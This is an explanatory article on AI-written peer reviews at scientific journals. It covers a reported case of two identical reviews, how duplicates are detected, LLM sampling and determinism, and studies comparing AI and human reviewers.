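# AI-written peer reviews at scientific journals, and the case of two identical reviews

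## What did journals report in November 2026, and what is a peer review for?

In peer review, independent experts assess a submitted paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. Each expert, known as a reviewer or referee, reads the manuscript and sends the editor a reviewer report. Some reviewers now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to produce these reports, and some hand over the whole task without telling the editor. In November 2026, word spread that scientific journals were flagging AI-written reviews. In one case, a single paper had received two identical reports that were long, focused heavily on methodology and seemed precise at first glance.

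Very little about that case is on record. News searches in seven languages did not find the original report, which may be in an editorial or a social media post that such searches miss. The journal, its field, the editor's own words, the journal's response and the fate of the paper are all unknown, as are the grounds for attributing the reviews to AI. An editor may have run detection software, a reviewer may have admitted using AI, or a reporter may have inferred it from the duplication alone. It is also unclear whether "identical" means that the reviews matched word for word or that they raised the same objections in the same order but in different phrasing. A word-for-word match could also come from an error that did not involve AI, such as uploading one report twice.

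The traceable coverage from those weeks deals with the wider problem of reviewers using LLMs. On 18 November, the French research-monitoring service LaLIST pointed its readers to an interview with Jalal Fadili, who heads a centre for AI and science at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The notice, *L’évaluation de la recherche par les pairs* (2026), ran under a headline describing peer review as at breaking point and reviewers themselves as turning to LLMs. Eleven days later, Blake (2026) reported the same trend on a technology news site, in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*. Blake also cites an editorial from the journal *Business and Information Systems Engineering*, but it concerns the number of papers authors submit. Blake mentions no flagged or duplicated reviews there, so the article doesn't establish that this is the unnamed journal.

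While reviewing a paper, the computational biologist Heng Li saw an AI system generate more than thirty bullet points about it. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, called it painful to imagine the authors' despair on reading such a list. The list's length fits the November account, but this is only one case and involves no duplicate review.

The firmest November report on how journals respond concerns AI in publishing generally. On the 12th, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter that commits them to keeping human judgement at the centre of AI use in publishing. Blake quotes Mandy Hill, managing director of Cambridge University Press, on "real risks emerging as more papers are created more quickly". In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, the political scientist and journal editor Kevin Munger (2026) describes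 receiving three requests over two months to review manuscripts that Munger judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. Munger wrote to the editors each time and learned that they would do nothing beyond letting Munger raise the matter in a critical review. These cases involved manuscripts rather than reviews, and Munger relied on experienced judgement to identify the AI writing, but they show that a journal may not act even when it has a disclosure rule and receives a complaint.

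The same month, however, Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reported on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors mostly preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid human experts. If editors can prefer AI-written reviews, the objection to the two November reviews has to rest on something other than their polish, and what that might be depends on what a journal wants a review for.

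### From submission to decision

When authors submit a manuscript to a journal, the editor or editorial office first checks whether it fits the journal and is sound enough to send to expert reviewers. Many papers are turned down at this stage, which researchers call a desk rejection. In *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *China Youth Daily* (中国青年报), the journal editor Wu Di recalled that the first screening used to cover topic, format and overlap with earlier texts. Editors now also check whether fluent prose has any content and whether the cited references exist. At IOP Publishing, the British physics publisher, the share of papers fit to send out for review fell from 63.5% to 44.5% in three years.

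If a paper passes, the editor looks for reviewers who know the subject and have no conflict of interest, such as a recent collaboration with the authors. Several may decline before two or three accept. They usually have a few weeks to read the manuscript and write their reports, often with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. In most fields the authors never learn who the reviewers were, and in some the reviewers do not learn who the authors are either. The editor weighs the reports and makes the decision, and does not have to follow the recommendations.

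Editors rarely accept a paper outright in the first round. More often they ask for a revision, and the authors return the new version with a letter that answers the reviewers' comments one by one. The editor may then send both back to the same reviewers, and a single reviewer who doesn't respond can stall the process. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes a paper that proposed using AI to relieve overburdened peer review and had itself been in review for over six months. The authors had returned their revision in less than a week, but then at least one reviewer stopped responding.

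In computer science, leading conferences do the job that journals do in other fields. A conference sends thousands of papers to reviewers at once, with a fixed deadline, and a committee takes the editor's role. Much of the data on AI-written reviews comes from these conferences, so it may not apply as well to medical or chemistry journals.

### What an editor needs from a report

Few editors are specialists in every topic they handle. They need a reviewer to tell them whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the result is new to specialists, and which faults a revision could fix. A verdict without reasons is of little use, since the editor has to compare one reviewer's reasons with another's. The editor also needs to know who gave each reason, because an objection to a statistical model carries more weight from a statistician than from someone outside the field.

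A report therefore helps the authors improve the paper and helps the editor decide whether to publish it. Turner separates these two easily confused purposes, and concedes that AI reviews can serve the first but maintains that the second still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom that editor trusts. On this view, the editors' preference in the Harvard comparison shows less than it seems to. Sound suggestions are valuable whoever or whatever compiled them, but a recommendation to reject is partly a matter of trust. An editor who believes that a chatbot's recommendation comes from a named expert has misplaced that trust, even if the recommendation is right.

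Comments also create work, because authors in a standard review cycle must answer every point, no matter who or what wrote it. Li bases much of the case against AI reviews on this obligation and is far less worried about AI reviews as optional second opinions. If a review makes thirty points and only five matter, the authors must still write the other twenty-five replies and the editor must still read them, even though the longer review may look more diligent.

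Human peer review has known failings. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, the working paper behind Dolan's story, call it the default quality control of scholarly publishing, but note that reviewers miss major errors, agree poorly with one another, favour some kinds of author and topic, resist unorthodox findings and take a long time. A fair judgement of AI-written reviews has to compare them with that system, not with an ideal referee.

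### Why journals ask for more than one

One reason to use more than one reviewer is that a paper may need different kinds of expertise, as when a paper on a new drug needs one reviewer who knows the disease and another who knows how to analyse trials. Another is that any reviewer will overlook things, and a second reviewer helps to the extent that the two do not overlook the same things.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's error does not predict the other's, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 40%, and the editor gains nothing from the copy. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If both reviewers have the same miss rate *p*, and their misses have a correlation *r*, the chance that both miss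 the flaw is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.5, the 16% becomes 28%. For any miss rate between zero and one, a higher correlation makes it more likely that both reviewers miss the flaw.

Duplicate reports can leave an editor worse off than a single report. An editor with one report knows that a second opinion is missing, but an editor with two that agree will naturally assume that two experts reached the same view independently, which would be strong grounds for a decision. Close agreement seems even more persuasive because human reviewers so often disagree. Anyone who reads both files can spot an exact copy, but not a shared origin behind different wording, so it matters what "identical" meant in the November case.

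### Why manuscripts are confidential

A manuscript under review is unpublished. It may contain a result that a rival group could publish first, an invention not yet patented, or details about patients. Authors submit it on the understanding that reviewers will use it only for the review. A reviewer who wants to show the paper to a colleague normally has to ask the editor.

Pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot sends a copy to an outside company on terms the authors never agreed to. Depending on the service and its settings, the company may store the text or train later models on it. Blake lists a ban on uploading unpublished manuscripts to public AI systems among four principles that have become nearly universal in publishers' policies, and notes that many policies specifically bar reviewers from doing so. Uploading a manuscript is a breach even if the chatbot produces an excellent report,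 because the reviewer has shared someone else's work without permission.

Publishers can remove this objection by supplying the tool themselves. On 28 October 2026, Springer Nature and Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced a prototype assistant for reviewers. *AI同行评审即将登场* (冯, 2026) reports that it runs only on a private, secured installation of Google's Gemini models, so manuscripts and reviewers' details stay inside Springer Nature's environment. This arrangement does not settle how much of the judging a reviewer may leave to the software.

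Confidentiality is also part of why the case of the two reviews is so hard to check. Some journals publish reviewer reports with the article, but many do not, and reports on rejected papers rarely appear anywhere. Unless the editor or the authors release the two texts, outsiders cannot compare them.

### Why reviewers work unpaid

Nearly all peer review is voluntary. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes it as unpaid service by scholars to their discipline, and adds that much of it falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Everyone who publishes relies on others to review their work and is expected to review in return, and a university salary is supposed to cover the time. Paying reviewers would also make journals more expensive to run, and might attract people who care more about the fee than the work.

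This arrangement gives editors little influence over reviewers. A reviewer gets little more than thanks for a careful report and loses no pay for a thin or late one, and authors usually cannot find out who reviewed their paper. Researchers also need publications of their own to get their next job or grant, and reviewing does not produce them. Verma calls the temptation to automate the duty "real", which is understandable given the rising number of submissions. Because reviewers are normally unpaid, the well-paid experts in the Harvard comparison were an unusual group.

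### From polishing a sentence to handing over the judgement

An LLM is an AI system that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training on enormous quantities of writing, followed by further training that favours helpful answers to instructions. When a reviewer pastes in a manuscript and asks for a referee report, the model produces text with the form and tone of one. The text may contain real insight into the paper, but its fluency doesn't prove that it does or that anyone has checked the contents.

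In an AI-assisted review, the judgements are the reviewer's own, and an LLM helps with language, checking or summary. Some reviewers write a complete report in their second language and have an LLM correct the grammar. Others ask for a summary of a long appendix, or for places where the text disagrees with the figures in a table, and then check the answer themselves. The Springer Nature prototype is meant to assist reviewers by pointing out passages that may need attention, so that they can spend their time on scientific judgement. An LLM can also comment on a draft that the reviewer has written, and Li cites a 2026 study by Thakkar and colleagues that found such feedback helpful.

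In the most extreme case, the reviewer uploads the manuscript to an LLM, asks for a report and forwards the result, perhaps unread. This is an AI-written review, meaning that its judgements and wording come mainly from an LLM. Less extreme cases are harder to classify. A reviewer might type six rough notes and have the model expand them into two pages, which may include complaints that weren't in the notes. Or the reviewer might ask for twenty criticisms, keep the eight that seem right and delete the rest, which could be seen as either reviewing the paper or editing a review of it.

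In the Chinese debate about AI use in manuscripts, 中国青年报 quotes the policy researcher Gao Yandong, who would ask whether AI has replaced the substantive work the author was supposed to do, rather than which tool was used or how much text it generated. Gao normally accepts language polishing, but says the author has to recheck any argument whose meaning it changes. This test can also be applied to peer review, where the substantive work is reading the paper and forming a view of it. A reviewer who has done that work could defend each point to the editor, unlike one who has only forwarded a chatbot's output.

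Whether the use of AI is disclosed is separate from how much of a review AI wrote. A reviewer might not mention using AI to check grammar, while a review written entirely by AI can be openly labelled. The largest open trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where, as King and Worthington note, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. AI wrote these reviews in full, but the committee knew which they were and could decide how much weight to give them, and none replaced a human reviewer.

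## How can two reviewers send in the same review?

Apart from a mistaken double upload, two reports on one paper can match in four main ways. One person may control both reviewer accounts. Two real reviewers may have shared a text, for example if a professor and a former student both accepted the invitation and worked from the same notes. Both reviewers may have used the same stock template. Or both may have given the manuscript to the same AI tool and submitted the result.

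These causes can combine. Someone with two accounts can paste a single chatbot answer into both, so proof that an LLM wrote the text would not prove that two people had used one. Editors have to consider the wording together with what the journal knows about the accounts. The table below has two rows for the AI tool because a tool that writes a new answer each time leaves different evidence from one that repeats an answer.

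| Cause | What the two texts would look like | What else would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two accounts | Identical or lightly edited, including remarks specific to the paper | The authors suggested both reviewers; the accounts share login details |
| Reviewers sharing a text | Long identical passages with the same typing errors | The reviewers work together, or one sent the other a file |
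| Stock template | Identical general remarks that would fit many papers | The same sentences in the reviewers' reports on other papers |
| Same AI tool, new answer each time | Similar criticisms, mostly in different words | Two separate chat histories |
| Same AI tool, repeated answer | Identical, including remarks specific to the paper | The tool has fixed settings or stores its answers |

### Duplicate reports before ChatGPT

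Identical reviews existed before chatbots. In *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*, published nine months before ChatGPT was released, Day (2022) searched 218,204 reviewer comments from 19 SAGE Publishing journals for repeated text. Day's summary for the Peer Review Congress, a research meeting on scientific publishing, is titled *Searching for Misconduct and Paper Mills in Peer Review Comments*. It reports that 357 of 62,974 reviewer accounts had produced comments that were wholly or partly duplicates. That is about 0.57%, although the summary misprints it as 0.05%. Reviewers with such accounts had reported on 972 of the 66,815 articles.

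Day found a cluster of 47 accounts that shared a number of reports. Editors had already rejected some of the manuscripts involved because they suspected a paper mill, a business that fabricates research papers and sells places on the author list. Day concluded that the mill probably ran all 47 accounts as fake reviewers. Journals often let authors suggest reviewers, so a mill can propose an invented expert whose email address it controls.

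Day considers isolated pairs of matching accounts much weaker evidence of fraud, since two reviewers might occasionally write the same thing by chance. That is plausible for the shortest comments in the exact-match search, which were only 20 words long, but hardly for a long report full of detail about one paper. Other pairs had ordinary explanations. Some reviewers had two accounts that the journal had never merged, and some editorial board members shared template comments. Reviewers also copied headings from the journal's instructions or recommended the same reference.

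Shared mistakes were stronger evidence. Day looked for recurring sentences with spelling or grammar errors, reasoning that independent reviewers would be very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same sentence. This clue is less useful for AI-written reviews, which rarely contain such errors.

Day's results can't be applied directly to the reported November pair. Day searched for text that recurred anywhere in the archive, often in reports on different papers, and left out comments that recommended rejection. The results therefore reveal little about how often two critical reports on the same paper match. They do show that an editor who receives two identical reports has reason to check who the reviewers are before asking which chatbot they used.

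### Searching a whole archive

Day's 218,204 comments form nearly 24 billion pairs, so one of the searches used MinHash, a method that finds likely near-duplicates without comparing every pair in full.

The software first cuts each report into shingles, which are short overlapping strings of characters. If shingles are five characters long, "sample" yields "sampl" and "ample". The Jaccard similarity *s* of two reports is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. If each report has 900 distinct shingles and they share 800, there are 1,000 in total and *s* is 0.8.

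A hash function then assigns every shingle an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each report. Each of the 1,000 shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two reports have the same minimum only if that shingle is one of the 800 they share, so the chance of a match is exactly *s*. The software repeats this with 100 different hash functions, reducing each report to a list of 100 numbers.

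To avoid comparing all these lists, the software divides each one into *b* bands of *r* numbers. It examines a pair of reports more closely only if every number matches in at least one band. The probability that a given band matches is *s*^*r*, and the probability that none match is (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The search therefore picks out the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With 20 bands of five numbers each, two reports with a similarity of 0.8 have a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of agreeing on any given band. Their chance of agreeing on none of the 20 is about 0.0004, so the search catches 99.96% of such pairs. It picks out fewer than 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3, so little computing time is spent on unrelated reports.

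In Day's data, the MinHash search found 98 accounts, while a search for exact duplicates found 29. Both methods compare strings of characters, so they can miss two reports that raise the same objections in different words.

### How an LLM picks the next token

How likely two people are to get the same text from one chatbot depends on how the software chooses each token. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A formula set out in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) then turns the scores into probabilities:

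*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose the software has written "The sample size is" and only three words can follow: "small" with a score of 2, "limited" with 1 and "modest" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of "small" rises to 87%. The software then picks one of the three words at random, according to these probabilities.

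Two runs agree at this point if both draw the same word. The probability of this is the sum of the squared word probabilities, which is 51% at a temperature of 1 and 77% at 0.5. If one run draws "small" and the other "limited", the difference affects the rest of the text, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) describes this property as path-dependence.

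### The odds of a word-for-word match

If two runs agree on each token with probability *q*, they agree on all *n* tokens with probability *q*^*n*. For a review of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, a *q* of 0.99 gives a 0.99⁸⁰⁰ chance of a complete match, which is about one in 3,100. If *q* is 0.9, the chance is about 10⁻³⁷. For an even chance of a complete match, *q* would have to be 0.9991.

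The first of these figures doesn't rule out coincidence across all of science. Among 10,000 pairs of AI-written reviews, odds of one in 3,100 would produce about three matches. But 0.99 is a generous assumption for free prose. Some tokens, such as the end of a long word, are almost fully predictable, but others, such as the one that opens a new criticism, are much less so. If a review contained just 40 points at which two runs had a 50% chance of agreeing, and they always agreed elsewhere, the odds of a full match would be about one in a trillion. The calculation also assumes that both reviewers used the same model and gave it the same instructions. Any difference in either would make a match even less likely.

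A long word-for-word match is therefore evidence against two reviewers having each run a chatbot with ordinary random sampling. One person with two accounts, a shared text, or a tool that repeats its answers would be a better explanation. The match is not evidence either way on whether an LLM wrote the text.

### When an AI tool repeats itself

Developers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would then require dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score each time. The same input should then always give the same output, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

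In practice, the output can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that AI services process many users' requests in batches and split the calculations across chips, which can slightly alter the numbers from one run to the next. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the texts differ from that point on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has more than one plausible wording. Companies may also replace the model behind a product name without notice, so two reviewers who use the same chatbot a week apart may be using different models. Engineers can eliminate the variation between runs with specialised software, though this has drawbacks, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes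 systems whose outputs are identical to the last bit.

The developer of a dedicated reviewing tool can change these settings, though users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't. They might set the temperature to zero, or fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its "random" draws, so that the same draws recur. The tool might also store each finished report and return it whenever someone uploads the same file. Two reviewers who had never met could then receive identical text. Nothing on record shows that this happened in the November case, but the company behind such a tool could find out from its logs.

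Tools built for reviewing may also produce very similar reports without storing anything. On a measure of diversity in *ScholarPeer* (2026), human review committees scored 0.43, while models with extra training in writing reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02. A system that combined several AI agents scored 0.31, so how similar the reports are depends heavily on how developers build the tool.

### The same criticisms in other words

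If the two November reports were "identical" only in the sense that they raised the same objections in different words, separate AI runs are a much more plausible explanation. The economist Joshua Gans routinely asks LLMs to review drafts before submission and finds that they may differ in style but "tend to pick up the same things". Detection software labelled two of the five reports on one of his papers as entirely AI-generated and a third as partly AI-generated.

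In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how closely reviews resemble each other, using all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A detection company had labelled 15,899 of these reviews as AI-generated. The researchers converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its language and content, and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Pairs of reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 when both were labelled AI-generated and 0.467 when neither was. The difference is small, and the two distributions overlap heavily.

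The contrast was much sharper in a controlled experiment. For 60 of the papers, the researchers generated new reviews with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. The gap widened to almost two standard deviations when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so bland summaries alone don't explain it. The models also reused phrases from paper to paper. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

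The AI reviewers also gave similar scores. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another, but only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers hardly agreed among themselves, with a correlation of 0.14.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity in their experiment comes from its design, since they used only two models and gave both the same instructions. Actual reviewers would phrase their requests differently. Embeddings also reflect both style and substance, so two reviews can have a high similarity and still make different criticisms. To find out whether reviewers raise the same problems, their criticisms have to be matched one by one.

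In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The three AI reviewers ran on models from three companies, yet pairs of them overlapped on 21.0% of criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. The instructions limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, which may have led all three to pick the most obvious faults.

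Evidence from real conference reviews supports the same conclusion. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used an LLM to list the problems that each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list, so if one reviewer raises eight problems, another raises six and they share two, the overlap is 33%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper.

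A shared writing style might make flagged reviews easier to match, so Gusev had an LLM rewrite older human reviews without changing their points. The overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so style can explain only part of the gap. But overlap also rose from 10.8% to 14.5% among pairs in which the detector flagged neither review. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, or something else may have made reviews more alike.

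AI reviewers do not all agree, however. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all 200. Among the six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the correlation between any two reviewers' rankings of the same papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. When they reviewed a paper again, the two most consistent changed their own rating only 5% and 6% of the time. In *APRES* (2026), models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, were especially likely to reach the same decision.

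Even among ICLR's 2027 reviews, two reviewers of the same paper typically shared only about a fifth of the objections on the shorter list. Two reports with the same objections in the same order would be far more alike than that, which would be unusual even for AI-written reviews. It would suggest that both reviewers used the same model, or a closely related one, with similar instructions. This could happen without collusion if both happened to prefer the same popular chatbot.

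### What a correlated second report is worth

The cost of such resemblance is easiest to calculate for scores. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the paper's true merit plus a random error. The errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter, and the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is ρ. If the editor averages the two scores, the variance of the error in the average is:

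(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and the second report halves the variance. If each score is typically off by one point, the average of the two is then off by about 0.71. With a correlation of 0.5 the average is off by 0.87, and with a correlation of 1 it is off by a full point, the same as with a single report.

Collecting more reports does not solve the problem. The average of *n* reports has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, which never falls below ρσ², however large *n* is. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 reports is slightly less reliable than that of two independent ones. Baumann and colleagues similarly argue that the biases of different human reviewers partly cancel out when an editor combines their views, but those of similar AI models don't.

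The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores. Good reviewers should agree to some extent, because some papers are better than others. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Svege found moderate agreement among human reviewers (between 0.50 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect) in 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. So the 0.49 correlation between AI scores at ICLR can't simply be used as ρ. But AI scores correlate only weakly with human scores, which suggests that much of the AI reviewers' agreement reflects something other than what human reviewers see in a paper, though human scores are also a poor measure of merit.

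Accuracy also matters. If a copied report has less than half the error variance of an ordinary one, the editor is better off with the copy than with the average of two ordinary, independent reports. Independent reports are useful only if the reviewers are competent, and anyone who argues for relying on similar AI reviews would have to show that they are accurate enough to make up for the errors they share.

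For written criticisms, the loss is that each review contains fewer new problems. Gusev found that in 2026, a third review of an ICLR paper added an average of 6.12 problems that the other two had missed, but in 2027 it added only 5.46. The average number of problems in each review rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3, so reviews had not become less critical. Authors had about as many comments to answer as before, but more of them were repeats.

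## What does an AI-written review look like, and why does it seem precise?

An AI-written review usually opens by summarising the paper and praising something about it. A numbered or bulleted list of weaknesses follows, often with a list of questions for the authors. Many items are requests for another statistical test, an extra control group, fuller reporting or a longer discussion of limitations. The tone is polite and hardly changes from one item to the next, and a missing reference may get as much space as a flaw that undermines the whole study.

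Much of this layout comes from journals and conferences rather than from the models. ICLR asks its reviewers for weaknesses and questions in separate sections. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had three LLMs review 300 papers from ICLR 2026 and told the models to return a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. So a tidy structure is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote a review.

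The wording and content offer better clues. *Artificial Intelligence as a Scientific Copilot in Analytical Chemistry* lists stock phrases, overly formal sentences, and comments that contradict one another, fall outside the manuscript's scope or request changes the authors have already made. The stock phrases could come from a reviewer who used an LLM only to polish a draft. A request for an analysis already in the manuscript is more worrying, because it suggests that nobody read the manuscript carefully.

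### How long the lists are

Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, to review 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They split these reviews, and 46,748 reviews by the conference's own reviewers, into separate points. Their totals average about seven weaknesses and three questions per human review, compared with about 13 weaknesses and ten questions per AI review.

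Length alone isn't enough to tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a report, though. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a rule that either banned LLMs or allowed limited help from them. Reviews under the permissive rule were only 5.5% to 7% longer. This difference measures the effect of permitting limited help, not of having an LLM write the whole report, and some reviewers broke the ban.

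Li saw an even longer list, with more than thirty bullet points. Besides the work of replying, Li objects that authors may answer every point without dealing with the paper's main scientific problem. Li concedes that authors might prefer whichever review requires less work, but considers a long review that misses the core issues far worse.

Li also points to a survey of authors at AAAI-26. They preferred the AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred the human ones, but said the AI reviews' three main weaknesses were poor big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity. These authors did not have to reply to the AI reviews point by point. Li found no study of the effects of AI reviews in an ordinary journal cycle, so the harm Li describes is plausible but unmeasured.

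### Why so many comments concern methods

A reviewer can ask for more methodological work on almost any empirical paper, because every study has a limited sample and uses one of many possible analyses. The reviewer can always request another robustness check, which repeats the analysis under a different assumption to see whether the result holds. Hamroun shows how easily LLMs find objections. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews, although they were reviewing the final, published versions of articles that leading journals' own reviewers had judged good enough.

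A reviewer can find much of what they need to comment on methods in the manuscript. Novelty is harder to judge, because the manuscript contains only the authors' account of what is new. The reviewer has to know what others have published, perhaps in the past few months. To judge importance and theory, the reviewer needs a sense of what specialists in the field disagree about and which questions they consider settled.

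Comparisons of AI and human reviews mostly fit this explanation. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that earlier models focused on technical validity and largely overlooked novelty. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human reviewers still criticised novelty more heavily than LLMs did, and Google's Gemini models focused more on method. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted criticisms into 14 themes and found that LLMs more often criticised papers for not comparing a new method with existing ones, called baselines.

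Human and LLM reviewers both raise technical and big-picture points. In the same study, human reviewers more often raised the computing resources required, which is a technical matter, and both groups frequently commented on experimental evidence, theory, clarity and novelty. A report that focuses on methodology, like those in the November account, is therefore typical of an LLM but could easily come from a human statistician.

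### Why the comments seem precise

Yang and colleagues also measured how fully reviewers argued each criticism, using a five-point scale based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. A bare claim scores 1 and a claim with evidence scores 2. A criticism that explains why the evidence supports the claim scores 3, one with wider backing scores 4, and one that addresses a counter-argument scores 5. The AI reviews averaged 1.75 and the human reviews 1.58, mainly because the model more often stated its reasons.

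The model's criticisms were less likely than the human reviewers' to concern the paper's ideas. About 38% dealt with concepts, contribution or the authors' awareness of the study's limits, compared with 45% of the human criticisms. The rest concerned facts and procedures.

For 600 of the papers, the researchers then gave the model instructions that emphasised what expert reviewers look for, such as the importance of the problem and the match between claims and evidence. Its average score for argument rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human level, but the share of points about ideas rose only from 38% to 41%. The new instructions made the criticisms look much more carefully reasoned but barely changed their subjects. An editor who judges a report by how well it supports each point could easily mistake such a review for a specialist's.

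The measurements have weaknesses. Gemma 3 27B is much smaller than the leading models, and it also labelled the criticisms. When a person checked 150 of them, Gemma's labels for whether a criticism included proper reasoning matched the person's only 65% of the time. Labels from a second model, Qwen3-32B, matched the person's 89% of the time, and most of the differences between human and AI reviews remained when the researchers used that model instead.

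Details from the manuscript also make a review seem more precise. A chatbot given the whole text can easily put the paper's sample size, variable names and section numbers into a standard objection. For example, it can change "The sample may be too small" to "the sample of 48 nurses in Section 3.2 may be too small", which adds no new criticism.

### What authors and editors have reported

Several researchers have described reviews that they believe came from a chatbot. *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (Nesseler, 2026) describes the case most like the November account. Nesseler was guest editor for a paper whose statistics seemed solid but whose theory seemed less certain, and picked two reviewers for their theoretical expertise. One wrote almost entirely about methods, criticising the power analysis (a calculation of how many observations a study needs),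 proposing another statistical model and suggesting that the author use an LLM to recategorise the data. The other made a few remarks about theory but also concentrated on the statistics, and made suggestions that conflicted with the first reviewer's. The reports had a similar structure, and both ended by asking for more on ethics, although the paper already had a full paragraph on it.

Nesseler suspected that both reviewers had used AI to write large parts of their reports. The chief editor replied that the reports counted as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked the box declaring AI use. Nesseler stood down rather than reject the paper on that basis. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the resemblance between the reports. Nesseler also admits to not asking the reviewers to assess specific parts of the paper, a mistake that might explain part of the problem.

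In *Personal experience with AI-generated peer reviews*, the linguist Lo Vecchio (2025) describes another suspicious pair of reviews, received in December 2023 for an article on historical linguistics submitted to *mediAzioni*, a journal affiliated with the University of Bologna. The two anonymous reports, of 915 and 857 words, were written in the third person and in nearly flawless English. Every recommendation concerned how the article was put together, and neither reviewer engaged with its arguments.

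Lo Vecchio gave ChatGPT the article and the journal's review questions, and got similar advice: cite more literature, add background, signpost the structure, and explain the method and theory. Most of the AI-text detectors in Lo Vecchio's appendix labelled both reports as AI-written, but GPTZero gave the second an 83% probability of being human-written.

The reviewers stood by their recommendations and said that English was not their first language, but did not explicitly deny using AI. The editors took no position, writing that their journal was "not the proper place to conduct a dispute on this issue", and Lo Vecchio withdrew the article. Nobody established who or what had written the reports. Lo Vecchio acknowledges that ChatGPT's advice might have coincided with the reviewers' own views. The evidence is also consistent with two reviewers having used a chatbot to turn rough notes into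 English.

According to Times Higher Education's *Elsevier journal under fire over ‘AI-generated’ review comments* (2025), the energy-policy researcher Keith Baker and several co-authors sent the journal *Heliyon* a paper about how proposals for a state-owned energy company in Scotland came to be adopted in Wales. Almost a year later they received a long list of comments, including 14 suggestions about statistical methods and reporting, although the only statistics in the paper were some figures from company accounts.

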